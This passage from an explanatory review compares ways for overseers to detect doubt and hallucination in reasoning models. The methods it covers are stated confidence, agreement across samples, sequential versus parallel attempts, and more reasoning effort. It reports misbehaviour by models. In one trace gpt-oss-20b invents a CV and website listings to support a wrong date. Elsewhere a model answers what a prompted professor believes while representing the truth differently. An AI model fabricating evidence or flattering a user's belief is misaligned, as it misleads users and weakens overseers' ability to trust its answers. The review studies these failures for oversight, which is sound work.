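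This shows that the trace contains useful evidence of uncertainty, but not that the model's confidence comes from the trace. The reader's and the model's rankings correlated at only 0.57, so they often differed on which answers were doubtful. A model could also have an internal signal of uncertainty before it starts writing, which could then shape the trace. On factual questions, confidence stated without reasoning already had an AUROC of 0.66, which is weak but better than guessing.

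The reader may also have had an unfair advantage, because it was instructed to add the correct answer when listing candidates. If the model considers only Oxford but the correct answer is Cambridge, the list should include Cambridge even though the trace never mentions it. When the model is right, the correct answer is already on the list. Wrong answers could therefore have longer candidate lists, which could raise the reader's entropy for reasons unrelated to the trace. Podolak and Verma do not report how much this affected the result.

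An experiment by Del and colleagues separates exploration from the measure more cleanly. They compared three ways of asking a reasoning model for its confidence. In a separate pass, a judge read finished traces and gave a confidence rating under three similar instructions. The table shows the average AUROC for each.

| Who gives the confidence | Instruction | Mathematics | Science | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
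| Solver | Plain request | 0.732 | 0.772 | 0.700 |
| Solver | Check the reasoning | 0.708 | 0.770 | 0.706 |
| Solver | Reflect on your certainty | 0.694 | 0.761 | 0.714 |
| Judge | Plain request | 0.704 | 0.762 | 0.718 |
| Judge | Check the reasoning | 0.738 | 0.764 | 0.715 |
| Judge | Look for signs of certainty or doubt | 0.676 | 0.720 | 0.680 |

The judge read the same traces under all three instructions, so the amount of exploration was the same, but its AUROC in mathematics ranged from 0.676 to 0.738. Telling it to look for hedging and hesitation worked worst in every field, which fits Yoon and colleagues' finding that removing hedging phrases from a trace improved AUROC.

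Exploration therefore helps a lot, but the choice of measure also matters. Podolak and Verma found a clear gap in mathematics between semantic entropy and stated confidence, even at equal budgets. For an overseer, the judge is also a poor use of money because it requires another pass over a long trace, and no judge gave nearly as large a gain as drawing a second sample and combining both signals.

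### Combining agreement with stated confidence

In their main experiment, Del and colleagues tested three reasoning models on 17 tasks: three in mathematics, eight in science and related subjects, and six in what they call humanities, which includes law and business. For each question, they generated ten samples, each with a full reasoning trace, an answer and a confidence from 1 to 100. They then repeatedly drew smaller sets from the ten to estimate how well each signal works with fewer samples.

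When there are several samples, stated confidence is averaged over those that gave the most common answer. The combined score is the average of that confidence and the agreement rate. If two samples agree and state 90% and 80%, the agreement rate is 100%, the average confidence is 85% and the combined score is 92.5%. If they disagree, the agreement rate is 50% and the software picks one of the answers at random. If the chosen answer has a stated confidence of 90%, its combined score is 70%.

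| Signal | Samples | Mathematics | Science | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 2 | 0.734 | 0.758 | 0.704 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Rows with the same number of samples use about the same amount of compute, because stating a confidence adds only a few tokens to a long trace. With equal compute, stated confidence beat agreement on average in all three fields, and the combination beat both by a wide margin. The combined score was best on all 17 tasks, whether it used two, five or eight samples. With two samples, it beat either single signal with eight on 14 tasks, all except law, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and AIME (competition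 mathematics).

Agreement does badly with two samples partly because it can take only two values. Suppose two samples agree in 90% of cases where the chosen answer is right and in 60% of cases where it is wrong. If we pick one right and one wrong answer at random, the right one has higher agreement with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and the two tie with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. Ties count half, so AUROC is 0.36 + 0.58 / 2 = 0.65.

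Stated confidence can break these ties. Suppose it has an AUROC of 0.70 both on its own and among the tied pairs. If it decides only the ties, AUROC rises to 0.36 + 0.58 × 0.70 = 0.77, higher than either signal alone. The combined score works in nearly the same way, because disagreement lowers it by 25 percentage points, and stated confidence can outweigh that only if it differs by more than 50 points between the two answers in a pair.

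Del and colleagues found that combining the two signals gave nearly the same AUROC for a wide range of weights, as long as both counted. The difference in how the signals rank answers matters more than the weights. The rankings differed most in mathematics and with few samples, which is also where combining the signals helped most. Going from two samples to eight took four times the compute and raised the combined AUROC by 0.04 in mathematics and 0.02 elsewhere.

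The gain in mathematics is probably overstated. AIME contributes a third of the average but has only 60 problems. One of the three models, gpt-oss-20b, solved about 98% of them by voting across its samples, so its AUROC depends on roughly one wrong answer. Without AIME, a single stated confidence averages 0.737 in mathematics and the combination of two samples averages 0.816. This reduces the gain from 0.129 to 0.079, closer to the 0.064 in the other two fields. The main experiment also told the solver to reflect on its certainty, which was the least effective way to ask for confidence in mathematics. Stated confidence would have scored higher with a plain request.

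Although stated confidence was the better single signal on average, agreement among eight samples did better on four of the 17 tasks. Its lead was tiny in physics and engineering but clear on AIME (AUROC 0.900 against 0.817) and in law (0.668 against 0.594). Law was the hardest task for these models, which answered only about half the questions correctly. Their stated confidence in law had an AUROC of 0.574 after one trace, and averaging over eight traces barely improved it. Agreement between two samples did better, at 0.614. An overseer should test stated confidence on questions from the relevant field before relying on it.

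Taking two samples instead of one gives a better signal of the model's uncertainty but doesn't make its answers more accurate. When the two samples disagree, the vote is tied and the answer is picked at random, so accuracy is the same as with one sample. In mathematics, accuracy was 89.6% with one or two samples and 91.9% with eight.

### Calibration over ten samples

The second experiment by Müller and colleagues seems to contradict these results. They tested 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models on questions ranging from simple recall to graduate-level science, with ten samples per prompt. They applied four methods of estimating confidence to the same 685,000 responses, so differences between the responses cannot explain differences between the methods. Only agreement among the ten samples, which they call answer consistency, produced well-calibrated confidence.

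Stated confidence mostly failed to separate right from wrong answers. The instruction-tuned models kept giving the same few high numbers whether or not their answers were right. Reasoning models did slightly better, especially the gpt-oss models on GPQA and on SciBench, a set of university-level science problems.

Both of the other methods use token probabilities. In *P(True)*, a model labels its own answer true or false, and the probability of "true" is used as its confidence. Many models gave nearly every answer a probability close to 1. The probabilities of answer letters had collapsed in much the same way in the team's first experiment.

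*Claim-conditioned probability* gives each token a confidence based on whether its likely alternatives would change the meaning, then multiplies these confidences together. The product is tiny for long answers. If each of 1,000 tokens has a confidence of 99%, the product is about 0.004%, even if every token is right.

The result for agreement is encouraging, but the format of the multiple-choice questions makes it hard to interpret. The models judged whether each of the four options was correct in a separate prompt, rather than choosing among them, and agreement was the share of ten samples that gave the same yes-or-no judgment. This format makes high agreement and high accuracy easier to achieve. A model that rejected every option would have perfect agreement and be right on three out of four judgments, without ever answering a question.

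When judgments are yes-or-no, part of the relationship between agreement and accuracy is also automatic. Müller and colleagues score every sample, including those in the minority. If eight samples accept an option and two reject it, the eight get a score of 0.8 and the two get 0.2. The minority is wrong whenever the majority is right. Suppose majorities are right 60% of the time, whatever their size. A majority's size would then not help predict whether it is right. But minority samples would be right only 40% of the time, so accuracy would still rise with the score. The correlation between score and accuracy across the possible scores would be about 0.9.

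One of the team's main summaries is this kind of correlation. Their calibration plots are better evidence because they show whether accuracy matches agreement at each level. The arithmetic questions also help because their answers can take many values. But the multiple-choice results do not show how often a model is right when all its samples choose the same one of four options. Ding's audit of GPT-4.1 came closer to measuring this and found that nearly half of the high-agreement answers on GPQA were wrong.

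The method also uses a lot of compute. Ten samples for each of four options make 40 responses per question. Reasoning models averaged about 4,200 tokens per response on GPQA, so one question takes roughly 168,000 tokens.

### Why the three comparisons disagree

The table shows the main differences between the studies.

| Study | Samples used for agreement | How the model stated its confidence | Main criterion | Better single signal |
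|---|---|---|---|---|
| Podolak and Verma | Ten, without reasoning | A percentage after one trace | AUROC | Semantic entropy |
| Del and colleagues | Two to eight, with long traces | A number from 1 to 100 after each trace | AUROC | Stated confidence on most tasks |
| Müller and colleagues | Ten, with written reasoning | A probability in a separate follow-up | Calibration | Agreement |

Much of the conflict between the last two studies comes from their different criteria. Stated confidence that ranks answers well but is on the wrong scale would score high on Del and colleagues' criterion and low on Müller and colleagues'.

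The choice of models also matters. Del and colleagues tested only reasoning models, while more than half of the models Müller and colleagues tested were instruction-tuned and had no separate reasoning phase. Both teams tested gpt-oss-20b, and their results for it are consistent. Del and colleagues found that its stated confidence after a single trace had an AUROC of 0.781 on GPQA, and Müller and colleagues found the gpt-oss models best at stating confidence on the same benchmark.

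Agreement also improves faster than stated confidence as the number of samples grows. In science, agreement trailed stated confidence by 0.092 with two samples and by 0.028 with eight, so it will look better in a study with ten samples than in one with two.

Which signal works better at an equal token budget may depend most on whether the samples contain reasoning. Del and colleagues compared the signals this way, running gpt-oss-20b at low and high reasoning effort. In mathematics, physics and psychology, agreement was a much weaker signal at high effort, while stated confidence remained strong. One reason is that long traces use up the budget after a few samples. Althoubi's results suggest another, since reasoning made two wrong answers to the same problem more likely to match. Podolak and Verma's samples contained no reasoning and so used very few tokens, which helps explain why agreement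 did so well in their study.

The AUROC figures are not comparable across the studies. Podolak and Verma pooled grade-school and competition problems, and a signal can reach a high AUROC on such a mix partly by separating easy problems from hard ones. Del and colleagues scored each task separately, which makes a high AUROC harder to reach.

For deciding which of a reasoning model's answers to check first, two full traces and the combined score are the best use of a given amount of compute. If an overseer needs a number to read as a probability, agreement over about ten samples is a better starting point, though it still has to be compared with a record of past answers. For simple factual questions, where reasoning adds little accuracy, disagreement among ten short answers is a warning sign that takes little compute to obtain.

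### Accuracy at equal cost

The extra tokens used in long reasoning and parallel sampling improve a model's answers as well as providing a signal of doubt. Researchers disagree about which method improves answers more efficiently. The studies below compare independent samples with *sequential refinement*, in which a model sees its previous attempt and tries again. This resembles one very long reasoning trace that contains several answers.

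In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) compared sequential refinement with independent parallel attempts. They gave five open models three, six or nine attempts at problems from two AIME competitions and GPQA. In the sequential version, they prompted the model to review its earlier reasoning and look for errors. Both versions chose the final answer by vote. Sequential refinement was more accurate in 43 of 45 comparisons, with one tie and one loss. The largest gap was for Qwen3-235B with six attempts on AIME 2025, where sequential refinement scored 76.7% and parallel attempts scored 30.0%.

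The budgets set equal upper limits on tokens, but actual use could differ. Each attempt could use up to 4,096 tokens, and the vote excluded attempts without a valid answer. If a problem needs 10,000 tokens of work, every parallel attempt may run out of tokens before reaching an answer, while a sequential chain can continue from where it left off.

The results fit this explanation. With six attempts, the sequential advantage averaged about 22 percentage points on the competition problems but only 4 on GPQA, where solutions are often shorter. One of the models, Qwen3-30B, averaged about 2,800 tokens per response on GPQA in the experiment by Müller and colleagues, so many of its attempts would fit within the limit.

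The matching also ignores the text a model has to read. By the sixth attempt in a full-length sequential chain, the model has written 24,576 tokens and reread a total of 61,440 tokens of its earlier work. Providers may charge less for text a model has already processed, but it is not free.

Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. In the main results, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on AIME 2024 with six sequential attempts is 66.7%. In the comparison of voting methods for the same setting, it is at most 56.7%, which is no better than the parallel result.

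In a follow-up test, Sharma and Chopra used budget forcing to make Qwen3-30B use its whole token budget on GPQA. Sequential refinement beat parallel attempts by 6.6 to 8.9 points at every total from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. Budget forcing matches token use more closely, but when a small total is split among parallel attempts, each one still has few tokens in which to finish.

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, found the opposite. With the same number of solutions, parallel sampling was more accurate than sequential sampling on both AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The researchers tested Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 distilled and Gemini 2.5 models, and gave each attempt far more room to reason, with up to 32,000 tokens of context for the open models and no set thinking limit for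 Gemini.

They tested three possible reasons for the gap:

- **The vote.** Parallel sampling combines several answers, while their sequential version used only the last. Applying the same selection method to the sequential answers sometimes narrowed the gap but did not close it.
- **The longer input.** A sequential model has to read its earlier solutions. But when the researchers put up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code before a programming problem, Gemini 2.5 Flash was as accurate as before (63.2% against 62.2%).
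- **Less exploration.** Models that saw earlier solutions reasoned much less and wrote more similar answers. When up to eight solutions accumulated in the input, Gemini 2.5 Flash used fewer than 2,000 tokens of reasoning on average.

Gu and colleagues conclude that the lack of exploration is a main cause. However, they matched the number of solutions, not the number of tokens. Later sequential attempts were so short that parallel sampling used more computation, so the study does not show how much of parallel sampling's advantage would remain if both methods used the same amount. The models reasoned less without being forced to, so allowing them more tokens would not have equalized the computation.

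The gap narrowed when the researchers showed the models the errors their programs produced on all tests, including the hidden ones used for grading. With this feedback, sequential refinement caught up with parallel sampling for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 14-billion-parameter distilled model, but not for the 7-billion-parameter one. A user rarely has such complete feedback, but the result suggests that another attempt helps more when the model has new information. Asking a model to find problems in its own answer worked no better than "Please re-answer", and with Qwen3 it sometimes lowered accuracy.

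The two studies are compatible if the better method depends on whether each attempt has enough tokens to finish. When the limit is tight, continuing one attempt avoids ending up with several unfinished ones. Once a single attempt can reach an answer, starting over explores more than revising. Neither study measured accuracy against the tokens actually used while also letting every attempt finish, so it is still unclear which method is more accurate for the same number of tokens.

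The lack of exploration also makes repeated answers less informative to an overseer. In one sequential chain from Gu and colleagues, Qwen3-14B's seventh and eighth solutions to a competition problem both gave 147, in nearly the same words, when the correct answer was 735. Counting such solutions as separate votes would show high agreement, even though the model had mostly copied its earlier answer.

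## Does either method reduce hallucination?

Only one study compares parallel sampling with longer reasoning. Sampling many answers and taking a majority vote reduced hallucination in all five models, mostly because the vote was "I don't know" more often. Longer reasoning had no consistent effect, and it increased hallucination in several models because they answered more of the questions they would otherwise have declined. Neither method added many right answers on factual recall questions once a model had reasoned a little.

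### How right and wrong answers can rise together

The hallucination rate is the product of two numbers:

hallucination rate = share of questions answered × error rate among the answers.

The table shows a model that gets 100 questions, first with short reasoning and then with two invented outcomes of longer reasoning.

| Reasoning | Answered | Right | Wrong | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
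| Short | 50 | 30 | 20 | 40% |
| Long, outcome A | 80 | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| Long, outcome B | 80 | 52 | 28 | 35% |

Accuracy and hallucination both rise in each outcome. In outcome B, the model's answers are more reliable than before, but it attempts so many more questions that it gives more wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, the score falls from 10 to 0 in outcome A and rises from 10 to 24 in outcome B.

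### Fourteen models with more time to reason

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models on questions to be answered without search or other tools. They used 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 from FACTS Parametric, which reflects what people commonly look up, and all 824 from FRAMES, which often requires combining several facts. They lengthened the reasoning by raising the effort setting or token budget or, for the open Qwen and DeepSeek models, by appending "Wait" up to 12 times. GPT-4o-mini graded each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and disagreed with human graders on two of 300 responses.

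Accuracy mostly stayed flat as reasoning effort increased. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort, but its accuracy almost didn't change on any of the three sets. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort, but didn't improve further at high effort.

Hallucination changed much more. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini's hallucination rate rose by more than 15 percentage points as its average trace grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens. The rate rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. It fell by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by more than 12 points for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, though that model still hallucinated more than similar open models.

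To find out why, Zhao and colleagues looked at questions that a model answered wrongly at one reasoning level but not at another. When gpt-oss-20b went from low to high effort on SimpleQA, 95.0% of its new errors were on questions it had previously declined to answer. For Grok-3 mini, 93.1% of the errors that disappeared became "I don't know" and the rest became right answers. Some of these switches would happen by chance if the same model answered twice at the same setting, but chance switches should roughly cancel out, so they cannot explain a net rise of 25 points.

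The wording of the prompt can matter more than the amount of reasoning. The standard prompt told models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate on SimpleQA was 30% with this instruction and above 90% without it. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined more than 80% of questions when given the instruction, so the researchers removed it for those two models. GPT-5 mini's 15-point rise therefore happened under a prompt that didn't ask it to abstain.

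Some of the changes occurred because the smaller budget cut the reasoning short. With 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash often stopped before reaching a conclusion and declined to answer, whereas with 512 it finished and answered, often wrongly. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to guess when its reasoning was cut short, so a larger budget helped. For example, one FRAMES question asks who would have been prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out only the new birth year and answered Harold Macmillan. With 512, it worked out that she would have turned ten in 1968 and correctly answered Harold Wilson. On FRAMES, 71.5% of the errors that Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided with the larger budget became correct answers.

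### Invented evidence in the traces

Zhao and colleagues also read the traces of gpt-oss-20b. One question asks in which year the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, an artificial intelligence society. At low effort, the model considered 2011, 2012 and 2014, wrote that it was uncertain, and declined to answer. At high effort, it considered several other years and tentatively proposed 2005. It then wrote that his CV might list 2005, that it remembered reading about the award, and that the society's website listed him among that year's fellows. The model had no web access, so it had generated all of this supposed evidence itself. It answered 2005, but the correct year is 1993.

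In another trace, the model had to name the main villain of a game released ten years before *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands* by the same developer. It assumed the wrong release year for *Wonderlands*, so it chose the wrong earlier game. Late in the trace it briefly considered the right pair, *Wonderlands* in 2022 and *Borderlands 2* in 2012, but dismissed it and kept its answer.

Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias. They report that the wrong final answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort. But the high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably appeared after about three times as many tokens. The figures are therefore poor evidence that the language model commits to an answer sooner at high effort, as the early-commitment model assumes. They fit better with the language model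 searching for longer, finding a candidate, and then writing much more about it.

Other work also links invented details to wrong answers. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that false intermediate facts consistently make the final answer less likely to be correct. It also reports a considerable gain in accuracy from choosing reasoning traces that state relevant facts without inventing any.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, compared reasoning traces about internet standards, where they could check every claim. When a model gave a wrong answer about a correct premise, its trace contained an average of 37 hedging words such as "perhaps", compared with 17 in traces that led to right answers. The wrong traces were also longer, at about 1,400 tokens against 1,000, so they contained roughly 60% more hedging words per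 token. When the researchers edited the traces to correct errors, only 22.5% of the wrong outcomes changed. Removing one invented detail may therefore not correct the answer, because the model can produce another detail that supports it.

### Parallel sampling on the same questions

In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues tested parallel sampling with five of the models on SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric. They drew 1, 5, 10 or 15 samples per question, each with its own reasoning, and took the most common answer. GPT-5 mini and o3-mini reasoned at low effort, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a budget of 1,024 tokens, and the two open models reasoned for as long as usual.

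The table compares how the two methods affect the hallucination rate. The last column covers questions on which a single sample was wrong but the vote among 15 samples was not.

| Model | Longer reasoning (SimpleQA) | 15 samples instead of 1 | Avoided errors that became "I don't know" (SimpleQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Up more than 15 points | Down 8 points | 74% |
| o3-mini | Up 12 points | Down about 5 points | 80% |
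| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Up more than 5 points | Down | 56% |
| Qwen3-8B | No reduction | Down | 97% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Down more than 12 points | Down more than 15 points | 93% |

For GPT-5 mini, sampling lowered the hallucination rate and longer reasoning raised it, although both used a similar number of reasoning tokens. Fifteen samples at low effort used about 4,400, compared with 3,300 for one trace at high effort.

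Accuracy barely improved. GPT-5 mini and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B gained about one point on SimpleQA from the first five samples and nothing after that. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained the most, 4 points with 15 times the computation. It was also the only model that replaced most of its avoided errors with right answers on either set (67% on FACTS Parametric).

A vote among sampled answers can turn errors into abstentions because every "I don't know" counts as the same answer, while wrong guesses often differ. Suppose that in 15 samples a model declines six times, gives one wrong name four times and gives five other wrong names once each. A single sample would be wrong 60% of the time, but the vote returns "I don't know". If all nine wrong samples gave the same name, the vote would return that name, raising the chance of a wrong answer from 60% to 100%. Voting can also withhold a correct answer, for example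 when five samples give the correct name and six decline.

The reduction in hallucination therefore depends on the model sometimes declining to answer and on its wrong answers differing between samples, which they often don't. An overseer can make sampling stricter by also declining to answer whenever few of the samples agree, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

### A little reasoning compared with none

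Longer reasoning looks more useful when compared with no reasoning. Zhao and colleagues tested six models with reasoning turned off (or set to "minimal" for GPT-5), and then with about 200 to 600 tokens of reasoning. The table shows the share of SimpleQA questions the models answered and the share of those answers that were wrong.

| Model | Right, without → with reasoning | Hallucination rate | Answered | Error rate among answers |
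|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20% → 41% | 25% → 15% | 45% → 56% | 55% → 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15% → 22% | 82% → 41% | 97% → 63% | 85% → 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% → 22% | 29% → 48% | 42% → 71% | 70% → 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% → 26% | 38% → 46% | 61% → 72% | 62% → 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4% → 3% | 77% → 30% | 81% → 33% | 95% → 90% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4% → 3% | 49% → 33% | 53% → 37% | 92% → 91% |

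The error rate among answers fell sharply only for the two GPT-5 models. It hardly changed for the other four, and their hallucination rates changed almost entirely because they answered more or fewer questions. Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate fell the most, by 47 points, but the model mostly just answered fewer questions and gave no more right answers than before.

Reasoning can help even when a question has no steps to work through. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) argues that reasoning mainly helps models retrieve facts they already store. For example, writing down facts about the band Oasis's early years in Manchester may help a model recall the name of a club there. *Thinking to Recall* tested this by drawing many answers per question and checking whether any was right. With reasoning, models reached correct answers that they practically never reached without it. Part of the benefit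 came from recalling related facts, and part from the extra computation that writing more tokens allows.

This also suggests why the benefit levels off. Once a model has retrieved what it can, further reasoning has little left to work with.

### A limit that applies to both methods

Zhao and colleagues derive a limit on how much extra computation can help with facts the model has not stored. They assume that the right answer A is one of m equally likely candidates and that facts about other questions give no clue to it, as with an obscure person's birthday. A procedure can query the fixed, trained model M any number of times, and each query may depend on earlier replies. The procedure then uses the transcript T to choose a final answer R.

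Everything R contains about A has to pass through the model and then the transcript:

A → M → T → R.

Let I(A; M) be the *mutual information* between the answer and the model, in nats, which measures how much knowing the model reduces uncertainty about the answer. Processing a signal cannot add information about its source, so

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; M).

A standard result called Fano's inequality turns this into a limit on accuracy:

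P(R ≠ A) ≥ 1 − (I(A; M) + ln 2) / ln m.

If there are 1,000 possible answers and the model stores no information about which is right, its probability of failing to give the right answer is at least 1 − 0.693/6.908, or about 90%. The bound is loose, because blind guessing would fail 99.9% of the time. If the model stores half the information needed to identify the answer, the minimum falls to about 40%.

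Procedures of this kind include one long trace, a vote among 1,000 samples and any combination of the two. The limit still applies if the procedure uses token probabilities, because the same model produces them.

The bound limits accuracy but does not determine the hallucination rate, because "I don't know" counts as a failure to give the right answer. The hallucination rate is the share of questions the model answers minus its accuracy. In the example with 1,000 candidates, accuracy is at most about 10%, so a model that answers every question must hallucinate on at least about 90% of them, and one that answers half must hallucinate on at least about 40% of all questions. Sampling can therefore reduce hallucination without adding information about the answer, as long as it helps the model decline to answer.

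For the same reason, the bound does not predict that longer reasoning increases hallucination. Hallucination increases only if the model answers more questions without giving enough additional right answers, which Zhao and colleagues show experimentally.

An overseer also cannot use the bound to determine whether a particular model has reached its limit, because nobody has measured I(A; M) for these questions. GPT-5 doubled its accuracy on SimpleQA with fewer than 500 tokens of reasoning, so its limit must have been well above its initial accuracy. A flat accuracy curve could mean that the model lacks the information or that it reasons unproductively. Real questions also often break the bound's assumptions. When some answers are much more common than others, a model can do fairly well by guessing, and many FRAMES questions require reasoning as well as recall.

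### Adding a search tool

Search gives the model outside information, so the limit no longer depends on the model alone. Zhao and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 mini on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which asks for hard-to-find facts that must meet several conditions.

With a search tool, extra computation raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and lowered the hallucination rate from 16.6% to 8.0%. The hallucination rate fell because the answers were more accurate, not because the model abstained more often. It answered 61% of questions, up from 58%, and the error rate among those answers fell from 29% to 13%. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the hallucination rate by more than 10 percentage points.

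The experiment does not separate the effect of more reasoning from the effect of finding more information, since a model with a larger budget can also run more searches. An overseer who raises the budget will usually get both. If a question depends on a fact the model may not know, looking it up is a better use of extra tokens than reasoning further from memory.

### Rewards for guessing

The share of questions a model answers depends partly on what its developers rewarded. Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that training and evaluation favor guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", even a guess with a 1% chance of being right raises the expected score. If the test instead deducts one point for a wrong answer, guessing raises the expected score only when the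 chance of being right is above 50%.

Some scores that seem to account for abstention still reward weak guesses. SimpleQA's F-score is

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n),

where c, i and n are the numbers of right, wrong and declined questions. Answering a question instead of declining it adds 1 to the denominator, and adds 2 to the numerator if the answer is right. The answer therefore raises the expected score when its chance of being right is above F/2. For a model with an F-score of 52%, that is only 26%.

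A model can hallucinate more without its F-score changing. GPT-5's F-score on SimpleQA stayed around 52% as its reasoning tokens increased tenfold, but its hallucination rate rose by 9 points. With a constant F-score, only about a quarter of its extra answers can have been right, so its accuracy must have risen by about 3 points. A user for whom one wrong answer cancels out one right answer would have been better off with less reasoning.

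Rewards for guessing could explain why models often decline fewer questions when they reason longer, since developers train reasoning models largely on tasks where only a right answer earns a reward. But Zhao and colleagues did not vary the rewards, and they leave the cause open. The explanation would also have to account for Grok-3 mini and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which declined more often after reasoning longer.

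### Current models at different effort settings

Newer models give more right answers at higher reasoning effort, including on factual recall questions. The independent tester Artificial Analysis runs *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions in which wrong answers lower the score and declined ones do not. In an early 2026 version, GPT-5's accuracy was 28.1% at minimal effort, 37.4% at low, 38.9% at medium and 40.7% at high. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 47.1% at low effort to 55.9% at high, while gpt-oss-20b gained only about one point.

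For GPT-5, most of the gain again came from the first step. The later gain was 3.3 points, about what we would expect from its unchanged F-score on SimpleQA. With only 800 SimpleQA questions, each accuracy figure has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, so Zhao and colleagues could easily have missed a gain of that size. Gemini 3 Pro's gain of nearly 9 points is harder to reconcile with the view that extra reasoning stops helping early.

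Measuring hallucination requires the share of wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the late 2026 version, reports accuracy and a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Subtracting the net score from accuracy gives the share of wrong answers for Claude Fable 5.2.

| Effort | Right | Net score | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
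|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 77% | 64 | 13% | 10% |
| Extra high | 78% | 65 | 13% | 9% |
| Maximum | 79% | 67 | 12% | 9% |

Fable 5.2 therefore does not hallucinate more with more reasoning, at least across these three settings. But all three are near the top of its range, and the large increases in hallucination that Zhao and colleagues measured in OpenAI's models were between low and high effort. GPT-6 Astra's net score on the earlier version was 44 at high effort and 43 at extra high, a difference too small to indicate a trend.

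System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, mostly compare one model with another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at very low reasoning settings. The gap was smaller at higher settings, but this comparison does not show whether either model makes fewer errors when it reasons longer.

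Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 on the public part of AA-Omniscience, and gave both more right and more wrong answers. Mythos 5.1's net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. A new model version can therefore change how often the model answers, even if the user keeps the same effort setting.

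Published hallucination rates also use different definitions. Artificial Analysis divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, including declined ones. At maximum effort, Fable 5.2 answers only 12% of all questions wrongly, but its rate by that definition is about 57% (12% wrong out of 21% not correct). In its September 2026 comparison, also at maximum effort, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra gave wrong answers to 51% of the questions it did not get right, and GPT-5.6 Sol to 92%.

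OpenAI's launch figures for the same two models are far lower. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that the company first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra, then changed it to 2% within hours and lowered Sol's from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate. An overseer cannot tell from a single headline rate whether more effort makes a particular model hallucinate more. That requires the shares of right, wrong and declined answers at two or more effort settings, on the same questions and with the same prompt.

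## Can either method reveal doubt that the model does not admit?

Parallel sampling can reveal doubt that a model doesn't state, but only if the doubt makes its answers vary. Long reasoning can reveal such doubt only if the model writes it in the trace and the overseer can read it there. Neither method reliably exposes a falsehood that the model repeats every time.

### Four ways to be wrong

Suppose a user asks a reasoning model ten times in which year a little-known bridge opened. The correct answer is 1931. The model could fail in four ways:

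- **Scattered guesses.** The model doesn't know, and its answers include 1926, 1934 and 1940.
- **A repeated mistake.** The model has learned a wrong date and answers 1913 every time.
- **Doubt only in the trace.** The trace wavers between 1931 and 1934, but the final answer is a plain "1934".
- **An answer the model represents as false.** Its internal activations represent 1931 as correct, but the prompt mentions a professor who believes it was 1913, and the model answers 1913.

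The table shows what an overseer would probably see in each case.

| Case | Ten samples | Stated confidence | Answer-token probability | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered guesses | Disagree | Often high anyway | Often high in each sample | May list several years |
| Repeated mistake | Agree | Usually high | High | Supports the wrong year |
| Doubt only in the trace | Disagree if traces settle differently | May ignore the doubt | Often high | Shows the doubt |
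| Represented as false | Agree while the prompt stays the same | May be high | High | May mention the professor |

By the time the model writes its answer, the trace has usually settled on a year, so token probabilities look similar in all four cases. In tests of models that read images and text, Welch and colleagues found that the answer's probability rose during the trace at nearly the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong. The probability was also higher when the trace mentioned the answer more often.

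Sampling works best when the model's guesses vary from one answer to the next. It fails when the model repeats the same mistake, because agreement measures only how stable an answer is, and a date the model has learned wrongly can be as stable as one it has learned correctly.

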